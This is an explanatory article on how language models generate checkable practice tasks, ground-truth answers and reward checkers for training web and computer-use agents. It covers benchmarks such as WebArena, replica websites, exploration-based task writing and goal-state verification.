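# Training Computer-Use Agents on Tasks Written by Language Models

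## What is a checkable task, and why have language models write them?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out instructions through a graphical interface, reading the screen, clicking, typing and scrolling in a browser or desktop software. Researchers call one that works in a browser a web agent. These agents are mostly language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, extended to take in images. Being good at conversation doesn't by itself enable a model to complete an online checkout, so developers train agents on practice tasks. People wrote these tasks at first, but since 2025 language models have often written them instead. The model writing a task works from a website or the data behind it and produces both a request and its correct result, so that a program can check what the agent did.

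### What an agent does, and what a task contains

An agent receives an observation of the current page, chooses one action, and repeats this until it submits an answer or runs out of steps. The record of these observations and actions is called a trajectory.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of self-hosted websites for testing web agents, offers observations in three forms: a screenshot, the page's full element tree (the nested structure that a browser builds from HTML), and a shorter "accessibility tree" that keeps only the elements useful for displaying the page, each with its role, text and properties. The agent can click, hover, type, press a key, scroll, switch tabs and go to an address. To aim a click, it can give screen coordinates. If the environment numbers every element, the agent can instead pick the number of, say, the "Add to Cart" button, so it doesn't have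 to locate the button in an image.

A training task needs an instruction, a starting state and a way to tell whether the agent succeeded. The starting state includes the page on the screen and whatever the site has stored, such as who is logged in, what is in the cart and which orders already exist. If the instruction is a question, a program called a checker can compare the agent's answer with a ground-truth answer, which is the correct answer that the task's writer settles before any agent attempts the task. If the instruction is to change something, for example by placing an order, the checker can look for the order in the site's database. Zhou, Xu and colleagues check the result and ignore the exact sequence of clicks, because several routes through a site can lead to the same result.

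A small example makes this concrete. Fan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *WebFactory*, a system that builds practice websites and generates tasks for them, give this sample question: "What are Cafe A's weekend hours?" Suppose the site is a little café directory, with these (invented) opening hours on one of its pages:

| Café | Monday to Friday | Saturday and Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| Cafe A | 8:00–18:00 | 9:00–16:00 |
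| Cafe B | 7:00–15:00 | closed |
| Cafe C | 10:00–20:00 | 10:00–20:00 |

Everyone who reads the table will agree that Cafe A's weekend hours are 9:00 to 16:00. They will agree because of two easily overlooked facts about the site. Only one café is named Cafe A, and its Saturday and Sunday hours are the same, so "weekend hours" has one meaning. An agent can also reach the page with the table by following links. If the hours were in the database but no page displayed them, the question would still have a correct answer, but no agent could find it by using the site. Somebody also has to decide whether "9am to 4pm" counts as a match, and this takes more care than one might expect.

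By contrast, the task "find a nice café" has no ground truth to compare the agent's answer with. Cafe C suits someone who wants to stay late, and Cafe B suits someone who wants coffee at seven, so a program can't determine from the table which is nicer. A person could still judge whether the agent's choice was sensible, and so could an LLM judge, which is a language model that reads the record of an attempt and decides whether it succeeded.

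Often a vague request becomes checkable once it has enough constraints. "Which café is open latest on Sunday?" has one answer, Cafe C. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* makes the same point with shopping: "Buy a shirt" is a poor task, while asking for the cheapest blue cotton shirt in size M forces the agent to search, filter and compare prices. (Even then two shirts might tie for cheapest.)

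### Two ways to train on tasks

The more direct method is supervised fine-tuning on trajectories. A person or a stronger "teacher" model completes the tasks while software records every observation and action. Training then makes the agent more likely to produce the recorded action when given the same instruction and observation. For the café question, the recording might have three steps: open the hours page, scroll to the table, submit "9:00–16:00". Recordings mostly show successful steps, so an agent that clicks the wrong link may land on a page they never covered, and over a long task small error rates add up. In *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of human demonstrations on real websites, the largest fine-tuned model got about 52% of individual steps right on new tasks but only 5.2% of whole tasks. That model was small by today's standards, but even an agent that gets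 95% of its steps right, with independent errors, completes 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent tries a task, the checker returns a reward, commonly 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training makes the actions in rewarded attempts more likely. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used one of the simplest versions, which keeps only the successful attempts and trains the agent to imitate them as if they were demonstrations. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) did much the same. Other methods also learn from failures. They have the agent try one task several times, compare each reward with the group's average, and make the actions in below-average attempts less likely. RL doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the task, and it gives the agent practice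 on the pages its own mistakes lead to.

RL needs many tasks because an agent learns only from tasks at which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If *p* is the chance of success, the variance of a pass/fail reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 0.5. When the agent always fails or always succeeds, the variance is zero and there is no difference between attempts to learn from. Amazon AGI Lab suggests concentrating on tasks that the agent currently solves roughly 30 to 70% of the time. As the agent improves, it solves some tasks more often than that, and developers need harder ones. Training also gets through tasks quickly. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026), a large training environment for web agents, reports collecting 1,800 trajectories in 30 minutes on 24 high-end graphics processors. At that speed, an agent could attempt each of WebArena's 812 hand-written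 tasks twice in half an hour.

The checkers also have to be reliable, especially on hard tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, and the checker passes every success but also 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 earn a deserved reward and about 48 earn an undeserved one. Nearly half of the attempts the agent learns to repeat are therefore failures, even though the checker was right 95% of the time. Amazon AGI Lab considers correct checkers as important as the tasks themselves, because an RL algorithm will optimize for whatever noise the checker contains.

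Researchers have language models write tasks because human-written tasks cost money and are slow to produce, and collections of them are small. Bai and colleagues gathered existing task sets to build WebGym. The three sets they describe as human-verified held 542, 300 and 130 tasks, while the two largest, which language models had generated, held 146,441 and 128,499.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues argue that a model can write and judge tasks it can't complete, because writing and judging are easier than doing. For example, a model can propose adding a product to a shopping cart, and recognize the product in the cart afterwards, even if it is bad at navigating the site to put it there. They tested this with Qwen2VL-7B, a small open model that completed only 1.4% of tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites. When this model proposed the practice tasks and judged the attempts, another agent's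 success rate on the same benchmark rose from 14.9% to 21.7%. However, that agent had already learned from recordings of a much stronger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, before this practice began.

### From toy pages to replica sites

Researchers wanted web tasks with clear rewards well before language models could write them. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) identified the two problems that have occupied the field since: collecting a large and varied set of tasks, and keeping rewards well defined and results reproducible while the web keeps changing. Their platform included miniature pages that software filled in from templates, with simple instructions such as clicking a particular button. The templates gave exact rewards and unlimited variations, but the pages and tasks were simple. Deng and colleagues found that an extended version of the set averaged 28 elements per page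 and 3.6 actions per task. Shi and colleagues also had crowdworkers write questions about real websites, and stored the web traffic so that agents could practise on an offline approximation of those sites.

Mind2Web addressed the lack of realism. Crowdworkers proposed and then demonstrated 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites, where the average page had 1,135 elements. ChatGPT already played a minor part by writing 50 seed tasks for each site, which workers saw ten at a time as inspiration and were told not to copy. Agents couldn't interact with the websites, because Mind2Web stored snapshots of the pages along the demonstrated route. Researchers could test whether an agent predicted the next recorded action, but not what would happen if it tried another route.

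WebArena, a month later, gave agents working sites again: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. The sites ran on the researchers' own machines, with scripts to reset them, and every task had a checker. But people wrote the 812 tasks, from 241 templates. That is plenty for evaluating agents but, for the reasons above, rather few for training them.

By late 2024, PAE no longer needed people to write tasks. Claude 3 Sonnet proposed tasks from just the name of a well-known site, such as Amazon.com, and the agent attempted them on the live site. Claude 3 Sonnet then looked at the agent's answer and the last three screenshots and returned a reward of 0 or 1. This training raised the agent's score on WebVoyager from 14.9% to 22.3%. The supply of tasks was no longer the obstacle, but PAE had no ground truth to check results against. Outsiders have no access to Amazon's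 database, so the reward depended on one model's judgment of the answer and screenshots. Human annotators disagreed with that judgment in 8.6% of individual attempts.

### The trouble with live sites

Training on the real web has other difficulties besides judging from screenshots. The most obvious is that actions there have consequences. A half-trained agent clicks more or less at random, and Amazon AGI Lab warns that it may delete data or buy $5,000 items. Chae and colleagues add that it can interfere with other users and break a platform's rules. Many sites also block automated visitors, with CAPTCHAs or services such as Cloudflare, which is a problem for RL because it requires an enormous number of automated visits.

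Website content also changes. Bai and colleagues point out that a shop's homepage may display different products on every visit, so the same clicks can lead to different outcomes. Over months, whole tasks stop working. Zhou, Yang and colleagues had to drop two of WebVoyager's 15 sites, Google Flights and Booking, and with them 86 of 643 tasks, because site updates had made those tasks impossible. *WebForge* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 12% of a sample of Mind2Web tasks had expired within a year. Developers can repair such tasks by hand, and *Fara-1.5* (2026), which presents another family of computer-use agents, describes refreshing the time-sensitive ones in each benchmark. This is manageable for a few hundred test tasks, but not for a hundred thousand training tasks. In the café example, if Cafe A starts closing at 15:00 on Sundays and nobody updates the ground truth, the checker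 will mark the agent's correct answer as wrong.

Finally, researchers can't reset a live site between attempts. If one attempt leaves a shirt in the cart, the shirt is still there when the next attempt starts. This is annoying in testing and worse in RL, where comparing several attempts at the same task makes sense only if they all start from the same state.

Training on live sites is still possible. WebGym did so with nearly 300,000 tasks, and raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites it had never seen in training. But WebGym has no database to check, so it grades attempts against rubrics written by the language model GPT-4o.

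Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties with a replica site, a resettable copy or imitation of a website whose code and data they control. *REAL* (Garg et al., 2025) provides replicas of 11 widely used sites with 112 tasks, mainly for evaluation. Training on replica sites followed in 2026. WebFactory's ten sites keep their content in fixed data files, and agents start already logged in, with no CAPTCHAs. The language model that writes the tasks can read those files, so for the café directory it can look up the hours and write the question together with its answer. The agent's actions don't affect real customers, and Cafe A's hours change only when a researcher edits them.

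Building replicas used to be the expensive part. WebArena adapted open-source software and imported data for each site. Chae and colleagues gave the job to a coding agent, which worked from screenshots of the original and produced a running site with its own database in 83.5 minutes on average, for $3.60. They made 149 sites this way, with 7,400 tasks, each with a program to check it. *Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) combined model-built sites with stored web traffic, which World of Bits had used earlier, and scaled RL to thousands of environments. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that their copies are not identical to the originals, and an agent that has only practised without logins and CAPTCHAs will meet both on the real web.

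### How well agents use computers in late 2026

The agents in these training experiments are mostly small, often between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and far less capable than the strongest commercial models. Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, released in November 2026, lists results on OSWorld 2.1, a test of work in real desktop and web software: 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These scores include partial credit, so they are higher than the share of tasks completed in full. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page says the preceding version has 108 long tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. On the leaderboard at Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, the top entry, the older Claude Opus 5, scores 77.67% with partial credit but completes only 44.33% of the tasks in full.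 *OSWorld2.0*, the June 2026 paper that introduced the benchmark, found that agents using the models of that time lost track of constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped checking their own work. These had become bigger problems than basic clicking.

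## How does a language model turn what it sees of a website into a task?

A language model can write tasks for a website it has never opened, as Claude 3 Sonnet did when it proposed tasks from little more than the name Amazon.com. But it has to guess what the site contains, and some guesses will be wrong. For example, the site may have no wishlist or may not sell the product named in the task. Most later systems therefore give the model information about the site before it writes. In some, a program or an agent first clicks around the site, and the model then writes tasks from the record of what happened. Others, which need a site the researchers control, give the model a description of the pages and the data behind them.

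### Exploring first and writing afterwards

To collect demonstrations, *OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) carries out actions first and derives tasks from them afterwards, instead of starting with a task. A program clicks, types and scrolls wherever it can in an app or website. It follows fixed rules and uses a language model (GPT-4o) only to write text for input fields. For every action, the program saves a triplet consisting of the screenshot before the action, the action itself, and the screenshot after it.

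GPT-4o then works backward from each triplet, first writing a low-level instruction for the single action, such as "click the dropdown to display options". It uses this to write a high-level instruction, a goal that could have led someone to make the click, such as "configure application settings". The recorded click is only one possible step toward that goal, so GPT-4o still has to carry out the high-level instruction to produce a trajectory for training.

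In the café directory from the previous section, the program might click a link called "Opening hours" on Cafe A's page, and the second screenshot would show the table of hours. The low-level instruction would be "click 'Opening hours' to see when Cafe A is open", and the high-level one might be "find out Cafe A's weekend hours". The model doesn't have to guess whether the site publishes opening hours, because they are in the screenshot.

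Sun and colleagues compared writing tasks backward with writing them from an app's opening screen and a few examples. They fine-tuned the same small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, on trajectories from each method and tested it on AndroidWorld, a benchmark that uses working phone apps. The model completed 17.4% of AndroidWorld tasks after training on the backward-written tasks, 6.3% after training on those written from the opening screen, and 9.8% when GPT-4o had added more tasks to the opening-screen set.

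However, exploring without a plan wastes many clicks. A shop page may have forty product links and one link to the account settings, so random clicks will mostly open product pages. *SynthAgent* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) first has a language model sort the elements of each page into functional groups, such as "Account Management" or "Search & Filters". It then tries at most two new elements from each group and saves the addresses it discovers to explore later. On the five WebArena sites, the average page had 46 interactive elements in about six groups, so the program makes at most about a dozen clicks on such a page. The trained agent completed 20.8% of 226 WebArena tasks when exploration used the grouping and 17.3% when it didn't, a difference of eight tasks.

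Each click again yields a before-action-after triplet, from which GPT-4.1 writes a task that includes that click as one step. Wang and colleagues instruct it to write tasks that involve finding information, reaching a page, or changing content. They also tell it to ask questions with an explicit answer and to avoid requests for summaries.

A single click gives the model little information, but *Scaling Synthetic Task Generation for Agents via Exploration* (Ramrakhya, Szot and colleagues, 2025) provides a longer record. In the paper's method, AutoPlay, a language model explores an app over several rounds and tries to reach new screens. Before each round it receives short text summaries of the earlier ones, since the full recordings would be too long for it to process. Another model then receives a complete recording and a "task guideline", a prompt describing one type of task. For example,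 the guideline for using an app's features encourages tasks that create, edit or delete something. If the explorer passed through a calendar, the task writer can use the names and dates of real events. It can also write many tasks from one recording. Ramrakhya and colleagues used this method to produce about 20,000 tasks in 20 Android apps and 10,000 in 13 desktop programs.

Exploration can supply facts about an app, but it doesn't show which tasks are worth practising, so the guidelines matter too. In a smaller comparison with 5,000 tasks per method, leaving them out barely changed the share of tasks a GPT-4o-based agent could complete (43.5% instead of 46.0%). But the AndroidWorld score of the model trained on the successful attempts fell from 38.2% to 26.7%.

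### Building a long task out of short ones

The longer a task is, the more often the model demonstrating it fails. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) address this by having an agent do a series of short tasks first, then writing a long task that combines them. A model receives a screenshot of a computer's desktop and a persona, which is a short description of an imaginary user, and proposes an easy task this user might do. An agent attempts it in at most ten steps, and an LLM judge checks the result. A model then proposes a simple follow-up based on the new state of the desktop. After up to six such subtasks, another model summarizes the sequence as one request.

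Suppose the agent looks up Cafe A's weekend hours, then copies them into a new document, then saves the document in a folder called "Trips". The summary might be "Save a document with Cafe A's weekend hours in my Trips folder." Anyone who receives this request has to work out the intermediate steps, whereas the agent that produced the demonstration only ever had to think about the next easy one. (Varying the number of subtasks also varies the difficulty.)

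Xie and colleagues compared this with asking a model for a long task in one go. The share of tasks for which they obtained a complete demonstration was as follows:

| Method | Shortest tasks | Longest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the whole task at once | 64% | 11% |
| Chaining subtasks | 65% | 52% |

Chaining helps somewhat here. When an agent completes only part of a subtask, a model rewrites the subtask to describe what the agent did achieve, and the sequence continues from there. This is reasonable for collecting demonstrations, but it means the agent's abilities partly determine the final task. People who reviewed 100 of the finished tasks judged 91% of them feasible and realistic.

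Ramrakhya and colleagues built a chaining procedure similar to AgentSynth's as a baseline for AutoPlay. Their agent completed 56.4% of the chained tasks, compared with 46.0% of AutoPlay's own tasks, but the model trained on the chained tasks scored 21.6% on AndroidWorld, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on AutoPlay's. They attribute this to the chained tasks being easier and less varied. The result suggests that the share of tasks an agent can complete is a poor measure of how much it will learn from them, although the comparison used their own version of chaining, in phone apps, and didn't test AgentSynth directly.

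### Invented goals

A model that has seen only part of a site tends to fill in the rest from what such sites usually contain. Suppose it has seen a "Book a table" button in the café directory but not the opening hours. It could reasonably write the task "Book a table for two at Cafe A on Saturday at 19:00", but no agent can complete it because Cafe A closes at 16:00 on Saturdays.

Ramrakhya and colleagues measured how much it helps to explore an app before writing tasks for it. For comparison, they gave the task writer only the app's starting screen and detailed hand-written descriptions of its features. The same agent completed 21.3% of the resulting tasks, compared with 46.0% of those written after exploration. Invented details were a common reason for the failures. To write "delete Thursday's dentist appointment", for example, the model has to know that the calendar contains that appointment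 as well as that the app can delete events.

Exploration reduces invention without ending it, particularly when the model writes from a single click. Wang and colleagues respond by correcting the task while an agent is attempting it. Three situations trigger a correction:

- The page contradicts the task, for example because the product doesn't exist.
- The task lacks a necessary detail that the agent can't infer, such as a username.
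- The agent is stuck, which means three actions in a row without effect or the same loop or error twice.

GPT-4.1 then rewrites the task to fit what the agent has found, staying as close as possible to the original. In one case, the task was to sort the search results for vitamin supplements by price and find the cheapest. The agent couldn't get to the intended subcategory, so GPT-4.1 changed the task to identifying the product with the lowest listed price in "Health & Household".

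After such a change, the recording still includes the agent's first steps, which it took toward a different goal. Once the attempt is over, GPT-4.1 therefore reviews the whole recording and deletes irrelevant steps, occasionally reorders some, or discards the recording. In one example, it removed a long series of clicks on a sorting menu that didn't respond.

When Wang and colleagues used both task rewriting and the later clean-up, GPT-4.1 judged that 96.5% of the trajectories completed their task. The figure was 47.4% without task rewriting and 73.8% without the clean-up. We should expect a large improvement, because a task that changes to suit the agent is easier to complete. The results on WebArena are more informative because people wrote its tasks independently. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B completed 8.8% of them before training and 20.8% after training with the full method. It reached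 15.9% without task rewriting and 13.3% with Wang and colleagues' version of OS-Genesis. Task rewriting accounts for 11 additional successes out of 226 test tasks, a modest gain.

Correcting a task too often can be worse than not correcting it at all. Wang and colleagues also reimplemented Explorer, an earlier system that starts with a vague goal and refines it at every step. Explorer changed the task an average of 8.6 times per attempt, compared with 2.0 for SynthAgent, and 68.3% of its attempts ran out of steps. The agent trained on Explorer's data completed 4.4% of the WebArena tasks, fewer than before training.

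### Underspecified instructions

Sometimes everything in the task exists, but the instruction leaves out a detail of what the exploring program did. For example, the program clicked Cafe A and then its opening hours, and the model described this as "check the weekend opening hours". Another agent given the same instruction might open Cafe C. If the training data pairs this instruction with the clicks for Cafe A, the agent learns to choose Cafe A even though the instruction doesn't name it.

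Shao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *HATS*, find such instructions by trying them out. They take a meaningful stretch of an exploration, have a model write an instruction for it, and then have an agent follow the instruction from the same starting point. If *A* is the original sequence of actions and *B* the new one, they compute a recall score:

*R* = (number of actions in *A* that have an equivalent in *B*) / (number of actions in *A*)

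If the original had five actions and the new attempt reproduces two of them, *R* is 0.4. If *R* is below 0.7, a model adds missing context to the instruction, such as the name of the café, and the agent tries again. Instructions that still fail after a set number of rounds don't enter the training data. Because the test compares actions, an agent that gets the right result by a very different route can score badly even when the instruction is fine.

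The score *R* also guides further exploration. Shao and colleagues say that more than 70% of the recordings from random exploration are of trivial actions such as opening a menu. They want more recordings of confusing actions, such as tapping a plus icon that adds an alarm on one screen and a city on another. So they reward the explorer with 1/(*R* + 0.01), which is about 1.1 when *R* is 0.9 and about 4.8 when *R* is 0.2. The explorer therefore returns more often to parts of an app where instructions are hard to reproduce.

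On a subset of AndroidWorld, three rounds of correction raised the average recall from 0.26 to 0.40 and the trained agent's success rate from 16.0% to 23.1%. With only one round, recall fell to 0.19 and the success rate to 15.6%. An average recall of 0.40 is still far below the threshold of 0.7, so correction evidently fails for many instructions.

The full method, with both correction and guided exploration, raised a 4-billion-parameter model to 22.6% on AndroidWorld and 20.6% on three WebArena sites. Shao and colleagues report 11.3% and 6.5% for OS-Genesis with the same model. Sun and colleagues had reported 15.2% for OS-Genesis on AndroidWorld with that model, so the apparent doubling on AndroidWorld is partly due to a rerun of OS-Genesis that scored lower.

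A vague instruction is defective only if the agent needs a missing detail and has no way to get it. Real users often write vague instructions, and the filter for generated tasks in *Fara-1.5* keeps ambiguous or incomplete requests if an LLM judge considers them realistic. For example, "Please book me a flight" is a fair request if the agent can ask where and when. During demonstration collection, another language model plays the user and answers such questions.

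### Writing tasks from the site's own files

Exploration works on almost any site, but the methods above mostly rely on language models to judge the attempts. On a replica site, researchers can instead base each question on the site's contents, which also provide the answer.

The idea is older than today's language models. *End-to-End Goal-Driven Web Navigation* (2016) introduced WebNav, a program that turns a whole website into a graph, with pages as nodes and links as edges. WebNav follows random links from a starting page for a fixed number of steps and takes a passage of text from the page it reaches. The agent is given the passage and has to find the page it came from. Following the links provides both the target page and one path to it. But a passage of text is a strange request, and WebNav could not turn it into something a person might ask.

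WebFactory adds a language model to this idea, along with much more detailed information. For each of their ten replica sites, Fan and colleagues store a knowledge file and a snapshot of the data. The knowledge file contains three things:

- **Navigation graph:** the pages of the site and the links between them.
- **Page affordances:** what a visitor can do on each page, and where to find the button or field for it.
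- **Workflows:** the usual sequences of pages, such as browsing products, opening one and adding it to the cart.

The data snapshot lists the site's contents, such as products, hotels or messages. For the café directory, the graph might lead from the home page to a list of cafés, then to each café's page, and then to its opening hours. The affordances would include a search box on the list and the "Opening hours" link on each café's page. A typical workflow would be to search, open a café and read its hours. The snapshot would contain the table of hours.

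Fan and colleagues call the program that produces the tasks a "task factory". It runs through these steps:

1. Choose a site, and load its knowledge file and data snapshot.
2. Choose a template or a prompt for a language model.
3. Combine it with entries from the data to produce candidate tasks of a given difficulty.
4. Check every candidate against the data and the knowledge file.
5. Attach a reference path to each task that passes, and store it with a difficulty label.

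A template for the café site might be "What are [café]'s [days] hours?" The program fills the gaps from the data to produce "What are Cafe A's weekend hours?" Templates can also include conditions, such as a price of at most $200. Templates are dependable but repetitive, so the factory also gives a language model extracts from the knowledge file and the data, and asks it for tasks that the templates don't cover. The model might propose "Which café could I visit at 18:30 on a Tuesday?" The agent would have to check the hours of all three cafés to find that only Cafe C is open then.

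The checks in step 4 are easiest to understand from candidates that fail them. These are again invented for the café site:

| Check | Requirement | A candidate that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The data has every field that the task mentions | "Find a café with at least four stars" (the site stores no ratings) |
| Visibility | A visitor can reach and see the relevant item | "What is Cafe B's phone number?" (it is in the data, but no page displays it) |
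| Path | A dry run along the known route succeeds | "Reserve a table at Cafe C" (no link leads to the reservation form) |
| Answerability | The data contains exactly one correct answer | "Which café is open on Sundays?" (Cafe A and Cafe C both are) |

The question about Cafe A's weekend hours passes all four checks, with 9:00–16:00 as the only answer. The factory then attaches the reference path, which goes from the home page to the list of cafés, then to Cafe A and its opening hours. The path documents that at least one route exists, though an agent may well find another, such as through the search box. The answerability check applies only to questions. For a task such as adding a phone to the cart, the factory follows the navigation graph to assemble a procedure that the site should allow.

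Fara-1.5 gives the model that writes tasks more freedom on its replica sites. The model can query the database and browse the pages itself, and it receives a few human-written tasks as examples of style. One replica is an email program with the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, so the model can look up a project discussion before writing a task about it. For live sites, the system explores each site once, saves a summary, and writes tasks from that summary.

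### Two meanings of "knowledge"

Fan and colleagues call their method "knowledge-driven", and "knowledge" here means two things. One is site knowledge, the file that describes a particular site. The other is the general knowledge a language model learned from its training text, which they call "internet-scale intelligence". It includes the facts that shops have carts, that travellers compare prices, and that "weekend" means Saturday and Sunday.

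Site knowledge determines which tasks are possible. It rules out questions about ratings that don't exist and tasks that require pages that no link leads to. General knowledge supplies a task's purpose and wording. For example, somebody planning a Saturday outing would want to know opening hours, but a table of those hours doesn't include that fact. WebNav had only site knowledge, and its tasks were always solvable but unlike anything a user would request. Without site knowledge, a model with general knowledge writes natural requests, but many are impossible.

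General knowledge is still worth something without the rest. When Ramrakhya and colleagues had a model write tasks from app descriptions, without exploration, their agent failed at almost four in five of them. They trained a model on the successful attempts anyway, and it reached 28.8% on AndroidWorld, compared with 19.5% for the same model before training. (The model writing those tasks did have the hand-written descriptions, so it wasn't working from general knowledge alone.)

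A model's general knowledge can also conflict with what it sees of the site. The booking at Cafe A for 19:00 came from general knowledge, because people do book tables for the evening. The better a model knows what cafés are usually like, the more plausible its mistakes about an unusual café will be. Checking the task against the site's data can catch these mistakes, but a reader who sees only the instruction probably won't notice them.

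### How many of the tasks can an agent carry out?

Fan and colleagues tested what site knowledge and data each contribute. They generated 80 tasks in each of four configurations and tried to execute them:

| What the task writer received | Executable | Valid | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither site knowledge nor data | 31.3% | 42.3% | 8.2% |
| Data only | 56.3% | 68.7% | 15.6% |
| Site knowledge only | 62.5% | 71.2% | 22.3% |
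| Both | 86.3% | 92.6% | 35.7% |

The executable shares correspond to 25, 45, 50 and 69 tasks out of 80. Data alone and site knowledge alone differ by only five tasks, too few to conclude that one is more useful than the other. Their effects nearly add up. Data alone brings 20 more executable tasks, site knowledge alone brings 25, and the two together bring 44. This would be expected if they prevent different errors, with data ruling out products that don't exist and site knowledge ruling out pages and actions that don't. The tasks also became more complex, so the higher rate didn't come from writing easier ones.

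The validity column is harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues don't define validity, and neither 42.3% nor 92.6% corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 80, so the figures may be averages of some rating. The experiment also can't measure the value of general knowledge, because every configuration uses a language model that has it.

In Fan and colleagues' own test, 69 of 80 tasks (86.3%) were executable, which is hard to reconcile with their claims elsewhere that infeasible tasks are "prevented by design" and that "every synthesized task is both executable and verifiable". The sample is small, so the true share of executable tasks could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 92%.

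They don't explain the 11 failures. They tested the tasks on "actual websites", which could mean the running replicas or the live sites they imitate, and they don't say whether the tasks had already passed the four checks. More generally, the path check can miss problems when the knowledge file, which coding agents produce as part of building the site, doesn't match the site. For example, if the file lists a button that does nothing when clicked, a task that depends on this button can pass.

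Evidence from desktop software suggests that this match can be poor. In *SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents wrote 182 applications, each with a manual of its functions. One agent wrote the code, and another compared it with the manual and added what was missing. When a third agent then tried these first versions with mouse and keyboard, they passed only 54.9% of the tests on average. Two rounds of repair based on these tests raised that to 91.5%. In a separate comparison, the pass rate started at 50.4%. Repairs based on reading the code alone barely changed it (48.8%), while repairs based on using the application raised it to 83.1%.

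Jin and colleagues allow a task to use a function only if the function passed a test, or at least a checkpoint or step within one. They exclude functions that failed, that nobody tested, or that the testing agent couldn't reach, so the rule excludes some functions that work. Two functions may also work separately but fail together, so a program rejects tasks with inconsistent starting states or unreachable end states. The finished request states the goal and its constraints but not the sequence of operations, because otherwise the agent would only practise following directions.

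Fan and colleagues report that better tasks also yield better demonstrations. They had OpenAI's computer-use-preview, a stronger agent, attempt tasks generated with and without site knowledge. When the tasks were generated with site knowledge, the agent's success rate rose from 42.6% to 84.3%, its average attempt fell from 15.7 steps to 9.8, and the share of usable recordings rose from 58.3% to 89.6%.

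These figures don't quite match the ones for executability. An agent can't complete more tasks than are executable, so a success rate of 42.6% is impossible for a set in which only 31.3% can be done. The comparison probably used other tasks, or removed the site knowledge and kept the data. Fan and colleagues also mention that they give the agent additional information from the site while it works, which improves its accuracy. Part of the increase to 84.3% may therefore come from this information rather than from better tasks.

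## How is the correct answer obtained and checked?

On a site that researchers control, a language model can look up a question's answer in the stored data or write a short program to compute it. If the task is to change something, there may be no answer to look up, so one approach is to build an example of the desired end state and test the task's checker on it. On other sites, a language model usually has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

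### Looking up the answer or computing it

WebFactory looks up Cafe A's weekend hours in the data file, which works when the file states the answer directly. Answering "Which café is open latest on Sunday?" also requires comparing the closing times. A language model would manage that for three cafés, but it might make a mistake when comparing three thousand apartments.

In their system VeriEnv, Chae and colleagues therefore have a language model write a small program for every task. When their coding agent copies a website, it also writes a Python library for the copy, which lets a program search the site or query its data without opening a page. One copy imitates apartments.com. A task for it asks the agent to sort the listings in Columbus, Ohio, from cheapest to most expensive, and to report the name and minimum monthly price of the first one. In simplified form, the validation program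 is:

```
results = search_listings("Columbus, OH", sort="price ascending", limit=1)
first = results[0]
return first.id, first.name, first.min_price
```

If the program crashes or finds no listings, something is wrong with the task. Otherwise, its output is the ground truth. The model turns this output into a checker with fixed rules, which Chae and colleagues call a judge. Here the rule requires the agent's answer to include "Reed-Hill Apartments". Other rules require an exact match, an approximate match or several phrases, and some check the address of the page where the agent ended up. The agent can't access the library, so it has to find the apartment with the site's own search box and sorting menu. The program uses neither, so running it doesn't test whether they work.

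A stored answer can also go out of date, even on a replica. Among Chae and colleagues' example tasks, the apartment question appears a second time with a different answer, The Charles at Bexley at 2,938 a month. They don't comment on the difference, but they report a likely cause, which is that the sites fill their databases with random entries and some reset scripts generate new entries instead of restoring the old ones. It is worth keeping the validation program as well as its output, because running it again reveals the change and gives the new answer.

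The rule can also check less than the task requires. One task, for a copy of Instacart, is to find the price of a family-size bag of basmati rice. The only criterion listed (the list may be abridged) is that the answer contain the product's name, which is already in the question. In another task, for a copy of Best Buy, the agent must sign in, save two products and report how many items it has saved. The checker accepts "2", so an agent can pass without saving anything. The answer to a similar task for U-Haul, the subtotal after adding several items and removing one, is much harder to guess.

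### Building the goal state

An agent can't pass by guessing if the checker inspects what the agent changed. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated 32,112 tasks with such checkers, for desktop programs and imitation web applications. Each task has an instruction, a starting state and a checker, called the reward function, that inspects the final state and returns a score from 0 to 1. To test the reward function, they also built a goal state, an example of the computer's state after a perfect attempt.

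Take the earlier request "Save a document with Cafe A's weekend hours in my Trips folder." In CUA-Gym, three AI agents would prepare it for training roughly as follows:

1. The Orchestrator, which coordinates the others, starts two virtual machines (simulated computers).
2. The Generator writes a script for the starting state, with an empty Trips folder, and another for the goal state, with the finished document in the folder. It runs each script on its own machine.
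3. The Discriminator writes the reward function. It has no access to the Generator's scripts or working files. It might give some points for a document in the right folder and the rest for the right café and hours.
4. The Orchestrator runs the reward function on both machines. The starting state has to score exactly 0 and the goal state exactly 1.
5. If something fails, the Discriminator writes a review, the Generator revises its scripts, and they try again, up to five times.

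Both of the Generator's scripts must also run without errors, and the reward function must not contain any of six shortcuts. For example, it may not set a variable like "chart_verified" to true without checking the chart, or give points just because a file exists. Wang and colleagues stop after five rounds because most tasks that still fail have ambiguous or impossible instructions, which rewriting the scripts can't fix.

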